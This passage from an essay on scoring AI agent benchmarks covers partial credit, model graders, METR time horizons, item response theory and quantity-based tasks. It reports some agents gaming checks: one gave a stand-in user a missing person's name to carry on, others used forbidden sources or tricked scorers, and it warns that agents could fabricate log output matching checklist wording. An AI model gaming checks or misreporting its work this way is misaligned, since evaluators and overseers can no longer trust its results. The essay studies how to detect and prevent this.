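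The graded score helps most with the weakest models. On the longest tasks, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B had success rates of 12% and 6% in one of the paper's tables and 8% each in another, but their graded scores were 0.23 and 0.07. Subtasks also show where runs fail. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even one subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Averaged over the models, the graded score for programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

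### Weights, easy steps and unplanned routes

In the rebooking example from the previous section, the choice of weights determined which agent scored higher. Counting every check equally doesn't avoid this, because a part of the task then counts for more if its author wrote more checks for it. One error can also cause many checks to fail. Comet failed 124 checks on the structure of documents and slides, and 84 of these came from a single family of tasks in which it hadn't made the slides the user asked for.

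Benchmark designers have tried to make the choice of weights less personal. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors. Xu and colleagues had someone who had not written the tasks check all the point values for consistency. These steps make the weights more defensible but can't make them correct, because users value the parts of a job differently. A ranking is more reassuring when it stays the same under a different scoring rule, as it mostly does on KNOWS. Huang and colleagues note that their rules for partial credit differ from task to task, so their scores can be compared between systems on one task but not between tasks. Only tasks whose result is already a quantity avoid this problem.

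Agents may also earn most of their points on easy early steps. PaperBench has a cheaper variant that grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on this variant and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.48. A model can evidently write a lot of plausible code without coming close to replicating a paper's results.

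One remedy is to give more weight to the end product. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) includes a task to work out a client's net worth, where reading the right files earns 1 point, correct totals earn 1, and the finished statement earns 2. Another remedy is to make sure that an agent scores zero if it does no real work. Qin and colleagues tried their checklists on four such runs, and all four scored zero.

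Milestones can also penalise an agent for a good solution that the designers didn't foresee. AgentBoard allows detours, but its progress rate assumes a single sequence of subgoals for each task, and Ma and colleagues had to edit about 5% of the problems to fit this assumption. VibeLifeBench partly avoids this problem by checking results, though some of its checks still test whether the agent called the right tool with the right arguments.

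If the final file is correct, the wealth-management benchmark's scorer can also credit earlier checkpoints that the agent seems to have skipped, such as opening the input files. This works well for runs that succeed, but an agent that takes an unusual route and fails near the end will still score lower than it should. Huang and colleagues accept any sequence of actions that satisfies the rules of a task, and their scorer doesn't treat exploration as an error where a task calls for it. In a card-matching task, for example, the robot may turn over two cards that don't match.

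### Points without a finished job

A more serious problem is that an agent can score well and produce nothing usable. Gill and colleagues show a slide deck by Comet that passed 59% of its checks and had an average checkpoint fraction of 0.54, but its layout was too messy to present. The share of checkpoints it passed in full was only 0.14, which describes the deck much better. This favours the stricter partial scores, at least for work where the parts have to fit together.

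Agents can also satisfy a check without doing what its author intended. Xu and colleagues saw one agent fail to find the person it was supposed to question on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that person's name and carried on. Agents can do this without having been trained on the checks, but training on them would make the problem worse. Qin and colleagues warn that a checklist gives the training process many small targets, and that an agent could learn to fill its log with fabricated output that matches the wording of each item.

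Several designs make this harder:

- Starace and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent and run its code again on a fresh machine, so that graders can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. They also searched the logs for forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code, and set the score to zero in the 10 of 646 runs where they found them.
- Huang and colleagues ignore an agent's own announcement that it has finished. Repeating an action earns more credit only if it meets a new requirement.
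- Xu and colleagues cap failed runs below 0.5, so an agent that earns 90% of the points on every task and finishes none scores 0.45, while one that completes half of its tasks and does nothing on the others scores 0.50.

Strict scoring can be gamed too, since an agent can write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Partial credit gives an agent more ways to cheat, but each earns less credit. It probably makes sense to report partial scores freely but be much more careful about training on them.

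### What graders cost and get wrong

Programs can check whether a file exists or a total is correct, but benchmarks often use a language model to judge questions such as whether an image suits its slide. A person needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench replication. In 2025, a grader based on OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 66 dollars per replication, on top of roughly 400 dollars to run o1 on the paper for 12 hours. Compared with human grading of five partial replications, it had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 falls when a grader credits requirements the agent missed or fails to credit those it met. A perfect grader would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. Using o1 as the grader raised the score only to 0.84 and cost 830 dollars.

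Writing the checks is often the larger part of the work. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to complete, and each KNOWS task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, including writing its scorer. Qin and colleagues reduced this work by having people write general rules once and a language model apply them to each task. A program then confirmed that every item quoted the task's instructions. This produced 713 items for 87 tasks, and about 82% of the items corresponded to an existing test.

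On KNOWS, the automatic scorers agreed with an expert on 82 of 100 individual checks. Suppose that the expert was right every time, and that a scorer gets any given check wrong with probability 0.18, whether the agent passed it or not. An agent that really passes a share s of the checks then gets an average measured score of

$$0.82\,s + 0.18\,(1 - s) = 0.18 + 0.64\,s.$$

Two agents with true scores of 0.90 and 0.50 would receive about 0.76 and 0.50, so the gap would shrink by roughly a third but the order would stay the same. Strict success would be much less reliable under these assumptions, since a perfect run with 25 checks would pass all of them only 0.7% of the time. Gill and colleagues avoided this extreme by correcting each scorer until an example made by a person passed every check. Partial scores seem to tolerate random grading errors better than strict ones, but a grader that is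 more lenient towards one model's style than another's can still change the order.

Model graders can also accept requirements that the evidence doesn't support. Qin and colleagues took items that their grader had marked as satisfied and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The grader changed its verdict in 78% of cases but still marked the item as satisfied in the other 22%. Scores from a different grader model correlated only moderately with the original scores (0.615).

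Judging progress from the logs alone was not easy for people either. They rated the progress of passing runs at 8.86 out of 10 and that of failing runs at 7.88. Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information to show whether a run succeeded. When Qin and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they compared a successful and an unsuccessful run on each problem, and 58 of the 74 pairs they could score were tied. In one pair, both runs met every requirement visible to the grader, and only the hidden tests distinguished them.

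## The case for estimating an underlying ability

When only the final tests can distinguish a good run from a bad one, an evaluator can still get finer information from pass/fail results by looking at them across tasks of different difficulty. Similarly, a high jumper either clears the bar or doesn't, but officials set the bar at many heights, so everyone who clears it at least once gets a height as a result.

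This method scores an agent by estimating its underlying ability, which can't be observed directly. It doesn't require weights for milestones, and an agent that fails all the hard tasks can still be measured on the easy ones. Floor and ceiling effects matter only if the agent fails or passes nearly every task in the collection. The method also handles one kind of threshold artifact, in which a small gain in ability produces a large rise in the success rate on a particular task. The statistical model allows for this instead of treating the rise as a leap in ability. The drawback is that the result depends on the statistical model as well as on the runs.

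### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon metric in March 2025. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* said the benchmark gave many people their first reason to think AI will matter a great deal.

To measure the length of a task, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). About four people typically attempt each task. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's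 estimate instead. The people who do the tasks lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

METR then sets up a scaffold for the agent on a small separate set of tasks and runs the agent six independent times on each task in the main set. A program scores each run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the agent tricked the scorer and change the score if necessary, so the scoring still involves some human judgement.

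The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. If p(t) is the probability that the agent passes a task of human length t, the curve is

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = a - b\,\log_2 t.$$

The left side is the logit of p, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. Each time the human length doubles, the logit falls by b. METR chooses a and b for each agent so that the predicted probabilities match the results as closely as possible. In this fit, it gives each task less weight if the task belongs to a large family of similar tasks. At p = 0.5 the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is the length at which a = b log₂ t, or t = 2^(a/b).

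Suppose an agent has b = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 8 hours. With t in hours, a is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log odds of 1.386. The task must therefore be 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter, which gives an 80% horizon of 8/2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours. This result depends heavily on the slope, b. With the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 3 hours if b were 1 and about 43 minutes if b were 0.4.

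An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly about software and have clear instructions and results that a program can check, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do a day's work in any job. METR also wouldn't call a thousand one-hour mathematics problems a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

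### Two curves with the same 50% point

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that every minute of human work in a task carries the same chance that the agent will fail for good. Success then decays with length like a radioactive substance,

$$p(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h},$$

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the 20-step task from the first section with minutes in place of steps. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, or about a third of the 50% horizon. For the agent above that would be 2.6 hours instead of 1.6. Ord's curve has no separate slope, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon.

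For an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the two curves predict these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve, b = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 64 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The curves are close around 8 hours and far apart on very long tasks. They also differ at high reliability: the task length at which the agent would succeed 99% of the time is 2.4 minutes on the logistic curve and 7 minutes on Ord's. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more short tasks, and the results would be very sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

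Ord's assumption can't be right if it means that every task has the same failure rate per minute. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon it then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, passed every run on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, and failed every run on another third. The failure rate could still be constant within each task and differ between tasks, but then the average success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. For example, if half of all tasks have a half-life of 2 hours and the other half have one of 32 hours, an agent passes 45% of 8-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. A single failure rate that gave 45% on 8-hour tasks would give only 4% on 32-hour tasks. So the logistic curve is probably the safer choice for a mixed collection of tasks, while Ord's is useful for thinking about how errors accumulate within a single task.

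### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR needs a human time for every task. Item response theory can do without one, because it estimates the difficulty of the tasks from the results themselves. Exam designers use it to compare students who sat different papers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, agent j has an ability αⱼ, task i has a difficulty θᵢ, and

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \theta_i.$$

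An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, it passes 88% of the time. METR's curve has nearly the same form, with b log₂ t in place of the difficulty. The main difference is that METR assumes a task's length determines its difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, applies the idea to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark k has a difficulty D and a slope s, each AI model m has a capability C, and the expected score is

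$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_k(C_m-D_k)}}.$$

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together. Results from models that were run on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale, so even models with no benchmark in common can be compared. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and an old model scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. The logits are about +2 and −2, so the second benchmark is 4 units harder. If a new model that was never run on the first benchmark scores 88% on the second, it is 4 units more capable than the old model and should score about 99.8% on the first.

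The ECI can therefore follow progress over a much longer period than any single benchmark, and it isn't limited to software. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It later changed its method, aiming to give better-justified margins of error and allow direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

The drawback of this coverage is that the unit has no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but it could have chosen any two numbers. A manager who hears that a model scored 155 can't tell from it which jobs to give the model, whereas "it does half of the software tasks that take a professional 8 hours" would give the manager some idea. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts ECI values back into expected scores on each benchmark. It also noted that when the index launched,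 a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be about four doublings, or a factor of 16.

A single number also hides differences between fields. A model with an overall ECI of 155 can perform like a 160 on mathematics benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it excels at its specialty. Developers can train for particular benchmarks too. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the index would understate how far behind those models are.

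Converting ECI values into hours combines the weaknesses of both scales. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI values with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so Naam's result is better evidence against applying a horizon to other kinds of work than against the measured horizons themselves.

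### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve is fitted on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this with METR's public data, which cover 26 AI models, ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and 228 tasks in 79 families.

Their baseline was a version of METR's curve in which all agents share a slope b and differ only in a. This predicted results better than METR's separate slopes on eleven of the twelve measures. They then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where all 26 agents share f. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, which can bend but in this case never falls. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each agent and found no improvement, probably because the agents didn't share one.

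Their second model uses item response theory and gives every task its own difficulty,

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect},$$

where Tᵢ is the human time. A task can then be harder or easier than its length suggests, and tasks from one family can be harder or easier together. The model also allows for the tendency of repeated runs by one agent at one task to turn out alike.

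The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For these agents, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

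The time horizon can itself produce a threshold artifact in a flat region. Suppose all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally hard, and a new agent passed 52% of them where the previous one had passed 48%. The true 50% horizon would jump from about 2 minutes to about 30, because the success rate would cross one half everywhere in that range at once. A straight-line fit smooths over such a jump, but its estimates for agents in this range may be far from the task lengths at which they pass half the time. The flat region may also help explain why the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell so much when METR revised its tasks in January 2026, one from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and the other from 5.4 to 3.5.

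A more flexible curve always fits the data it was built from at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian needed to check its predictions on other data. They split the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scores test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The 50% version gives the same penalty for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and each success on a longer one.

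With three ways of weighting the tasks, this made twelve measures, and both new models scored better on average than the baseline on all of them. Much of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these agents' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. The improvement for most individual agents is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them. The three fits are nearly the same for the strongest agents, and the headline figures for recent AI models hardly change.

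Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities αⱼ from their second model, rescaled them with two constants, u and v, and plotted 2^(u+vα) as if it were a number of minutes. Surprisingly, the result almost reproduced METR's curve (R² = 0.996 on the logarithmic scale) and was visibly closer to it than the second model's own time horizons. They chose u and v to make the match as close as possible, but the two constants can only shift and stretch the points on that scale, so this choice doesn't explain the agreement in shape.

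This is probably because METR's fit uses an agent's results on every task, and the flat region covers only some of them. The straight line is wrong there but nearly right over the whole set, so it still estimates ability well. If f does bend, METR's curve is closer to a chart of general ability on its tasks, labelled in hours, than to a chart of the task lengths at which agents pass half the time. It is still useful for ranking models or following a trend. None of the fits use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also assume that the tasks represent real work, which many of METR's other critics doubt.

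### How firm the numbers are

To measure an agent with a long time horizon, evaluators need long tasks that it sometimes fails, and these are scarce. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number estimated to take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. The revision still narrowed the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 110 to 1,268 minutes down to 170 to 729 minutes, while the estimate rose from 289 to 320 minutes.

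The next model used up most of this improvement. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, which left five to show where its ability ended. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit.

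The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the revised set. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Since it had no strict rule for selecting tasks, neither figure is obviously right.

METR's fit also treats the human times as exact. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Their intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for people who had failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all too fast or all too slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

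The trend is more robust than the levels. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows with task length can change it. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and agents would be progressing faster than the chart indicates. ErnestScribbler identifies this as the one bias that can't be tested with the public data.

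Human time also predicts AI success less well outside software. When METR tried video-understanding tasks, it found little correlation between the time people took and how often AI models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If human time hardly affects success, the curve relating the two is nearly flat and its 50% point could be almost anywhere. The tasks may still have a consistent order of difficulty, which researchers could find using item response theory, but some property other than time would have to explain it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the best choice for robots may not be time.

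### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and concluded that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

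The update also includes work that a program can't easily score. Models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. A time horizon for software tasks with checkable answers doesn't measure this kind of judgement.

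Measuring agents on longer tasks will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. With 320-hour tasks, the same design would need 32,000 hours. The relation between human time and difficulty could also become flat or steep again on tasks longer than those available now, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, and a fit that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal the change.

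Cotra raises a different doubt about tasks that take weeks, based on how easily long projects can be divided. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but they can fairly easily divide a month-long software project, and a project of several years nearly always needs a team. If very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make steady progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon would stop meaning much. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

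### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

People use horizons and indices to say how fast AI is improving and whether a new model is a big advance. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no available measure can support such claims. They need an interval scale, on which each extra unit stands for the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. Every measure of AI capability is only related to what people care about, and may stretch some parts of that scale and compress others. For example, any success at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and raising the success rate afterwards would matter much less. Lewis accepts that higher scores generally go with greater ability, so benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another.

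Epoch AI takes a different position on its own index. It describes the ECI as linear and says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. There is something behind this, because equal steps in the index change the logit of the expected score on a given benchmark by equal amounts. But the scale owes this property to the formula that Epoch AI chose. Take the Rasch model and define A = e^α and D = e^θ. The probability of a pass is then

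$$p = \frac{A}{A + D},$$

which gives exactly the same predictions for every agent and every task. Four models with abilities α of 1, 2, 3 and 4 seem to improve at a steady rate. On the other scale their abilities are 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6, and progress seems to be exploding. No record of passes and failures, however long, can favour one scale over the other, so Lewis is right that the data alone don't provide an interval scale of ability.

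A better defense of the time horizon is that hours are a real unit. "The 50% horizon on these tasks rose from about 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6" describes tasks and people, and it can be true even if no one has a scale of ability. Lewis's objection applies only when someone infers that ability rose by the same proportion, or that each doubling was an equal advance. That inference clearly fails in the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found.

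Some claims about acceleration also hold when the scale changes. If progress suddenly becomes twice as fast, the slopes just before and just after the change are measured at almost the same level of ability. Any smooth stretching of the scale affects both slopes equally, so their ratio stays at two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for breaks of this kind and finds acceleration on three metrics. These are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have focused their training. It finds no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that metric and might have missed one.

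Comparing average progress over two long periods is less safe, yet an important decision may depend on it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a METR investigation found capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. The published measurement uses AECI, an internal version of the ECI.

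Suppose such an index rose from 140 to 150 in the first year and from 150 to 170 in the second. If every point is worth the same, the rate of progress doubled, but if points above 150 are worth half as much, it didn't change. METR's investigators had other evidence, including most of what they said they found most informative, but the public version of the report omits it. Outside readers therefore have to rely on the assumption Lewis criticizes. A threshold defined in hours of human work, or in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, would avoid the problem, though someone would still have to pay for the tasks.

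## The case for tasks whose result is a quantity

Some tasks produce a number with its own unit, such as the seconds a program takes to run, the loss of a trained model (a measure of how badly it predicts) or the money a business has at the end of the year. Evaluators who ask an agent to improve such a number as much as it can don't have to set a pass mark in advance, divide the work into milestones or fit a statistical model.

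A measured quantity can also keep improving after the pass rate has stopped rising. If the task is to make a script run in under an hour, an agent that gets it down to 50 minutes and one that gets it down to 10 both pass, though the second did far better. An agent that only cuts the time from 100 minutes to 95 fails, but the script's running time still shows some progress.

Tasks whose result is a quantity are useful for comparing models that already pass most pass/fail tasks. METR (2026) used Budget NanoGPT Speedrun in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The task is a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its result on this task and information from Anthropic.

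The contest does have a pass mark, since the trained model must reach the required accuracy. Otherwise an agent could save time by stopping the training early. Most tasks of this kind need a similar check, because a script that copied a finished model instead of training one would run very quickly. But the check only determines whether a result is valid, and good agents that pass it can still get very different scores.

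### Putting different numbers on one scale

Evaluators can't average a running time in seconds with a loss of 3.3. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from 2024, solved this with two fixed points. Each task comes with a working but unimpressive starting solution, which scores 0, and METR's own strong reference solution scores 1. A result x then scores

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{ref}} - x_{\text{start}}},$$

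so a result halfway between the two gets 0.5 and one that beats the reference gets more than 1.

Human experts and agents worked under the same conditions and could check their scores as they went. This makes it fair to count the best of several attempts, whereas doing so with pass@k is a problem when nobody can tell which run succeeded. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Most of this pattern would not have been visible if they had been compared at only one time budget.

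The size of a gain depends on the reference solution and on whether the evaluator uses the number itself or its logarithm. Suppose a script takes 100 minutes at the start, and compare a reference solution that takes 50 minutes with one that takes 20:

| Running time | Linear, reference 50 | Logarithmic, reference 50 | Linear, reference 20 | Logarithmic, reference 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
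| 50 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 25 minutes | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 12.5 minutes | 1.75 | 3.00 | 1.09 | 1.29 |

The last halving adds between 0.16 and 1.00 to the score, depending on how the score is calculated. A linear scale gives every minute saved the same value, so the score has a ceiling, reached when the script takes no time (2.00 with the first reference). A logarithmic scale gives every halving the same value and has no ceiling. Someone who runs the script once a day probably cares about minutes, while someone who wants to run as many experiments as possible on a fixed number of machines probably cares about ratios.

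The choice of scale can change which agent ranks first. Suppose there are two such scripts, both with a reference time of 50 minutes. One agent halves both running times and averages 1.00 on either scale. Another leaves one script unchanged and cuts the other to 20 minutes, averaging 0.80 on the linear scale and 1.16 on the logarithmic one.

A score expressed as a fraction of a reference result depends heavily on which reference is chosen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a new training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. If the human method had added 20 points to a benchmark score, the agents would have added 3. Compared with a paper that added only 6 points, the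 same 3-point gain would have counted as 50%. The 15% figure describes the agents' performance relative to this particular method and does not mean that they have 15% of a researcher's ability.

### From a curve of progress to a ratio of times

Evaluators can avoid choosing a scale if they compare how long people take to reach the same result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, reducing the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further).

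People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If A(t) is the performance after t hours with the older model and B(t) is the performance with the newer one, the method finds the time t* at which

$$B(t^*) = A(8), \qquad \text{speed-up} = \frac{8}{t^*} = \frac{8}{4.4} \approx 1.8.$$

The scale on which METR measures performance doesn't affect this step, because two scripts with equal running times also have equal logarithms. The scale can matter earlier, if the researchers average several participants' results to draw each curve. But the final ratio compares hours with hours, so it is a good answer to Lewis's complaint that AI capability has no proper scale.

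A large speed-up in reaching a target can go with a small difference in the final results. Suppose that after eight hours people with the older model have cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 40, while people with the newer one reach 40 minutes after 4.4 hours and 34 minutes after eight. The speed-up is 1.8, because people with the newer model reach 40 minutes in 4.4 hours instead of eight, but the final running times differ by only 15%. Most people find the easy improvements early, so each further minute takes longer to save. The speed-up could also be different for a target that people reach in two hours.

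There is a practical reason to compare two models, as METR did, without including a group that has no AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more software developers had declined to join a METR study because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least. The recorded time per task had also become unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. A fixed task with a limit on active human time avoids many of these problems, though it leaves out the time and money the agents use while nobody is watching.

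Measuring time is still better than asking people how much time they save. In METR's trial from early 2025, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. But people with better tools also change which tasks they do. METR distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in the value of the work, and finds that the three can differ substantially. The pilot measures only the speed-up on old tasks, and only for one script.

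### Medals, prices and the return of the pass mark

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) measures continuous results but converts them to pass/fail for its main result. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An agent's predictions get a precise score on data it hasn't seen. But each competition has its own metric, as *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) explains, so MLE-bench needs the human leaderboards as a common scale. Its main result is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal.

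Medals are easy to understand, and they tie the score to what skilled people achieved on the same problem. But they also bring back threshold artifacts. An agent that rises from the bottom of the leaderboard to one place below bronze gets no credit, but rising one more place counts as a success. Where many teams have almost the same score, a change in the fourth decimal place could decide the medal. Scoring the agent by its leaderboard position would remove the pass mark, but a tiny improvement could still move it up dozens of places in a crowded competition and hardly at all in a sparse one.

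The best agent of 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports medals in 43.56% and gold in 22.67%. Reporting both figures recovers some of the information that a single threshold loses. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in 85.71%, or six of seven competitions, with one run each. The seven came from a smaller, 22-competition version of the benchmark, so the figure isn't comparable with the results on all 75.

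METR also converted numerical scores into passes and failures when it included RE-Bench in its first time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The study counted each RE-Bench task as eight hours long and used human results to set the pass mark. The logistic fit needs binary outcomes, so METR had to discard how far above or below the mark each run scored.

A benchmark scored in money can still be pass/fail on each task. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from 2025, uses more than 1,400 real freelance software jobs worth a million dollars in total, and a model earns the price of each job it completes. An almost finished job earns nothing, so the total is a success rate weighted by price. In Vending-Bench, also from 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. Its score is what the business is worth at the end, which is a quantity with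 no pass mark.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions the player uses. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built it, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the upper median as the human baseline (third place if four or five people finished). If the baseline is h actions and the agent needs a, the level score in the official scorer is

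$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

and a level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The formula in the foundation's paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026) uses the version above.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, level l has weight l, and the game score is

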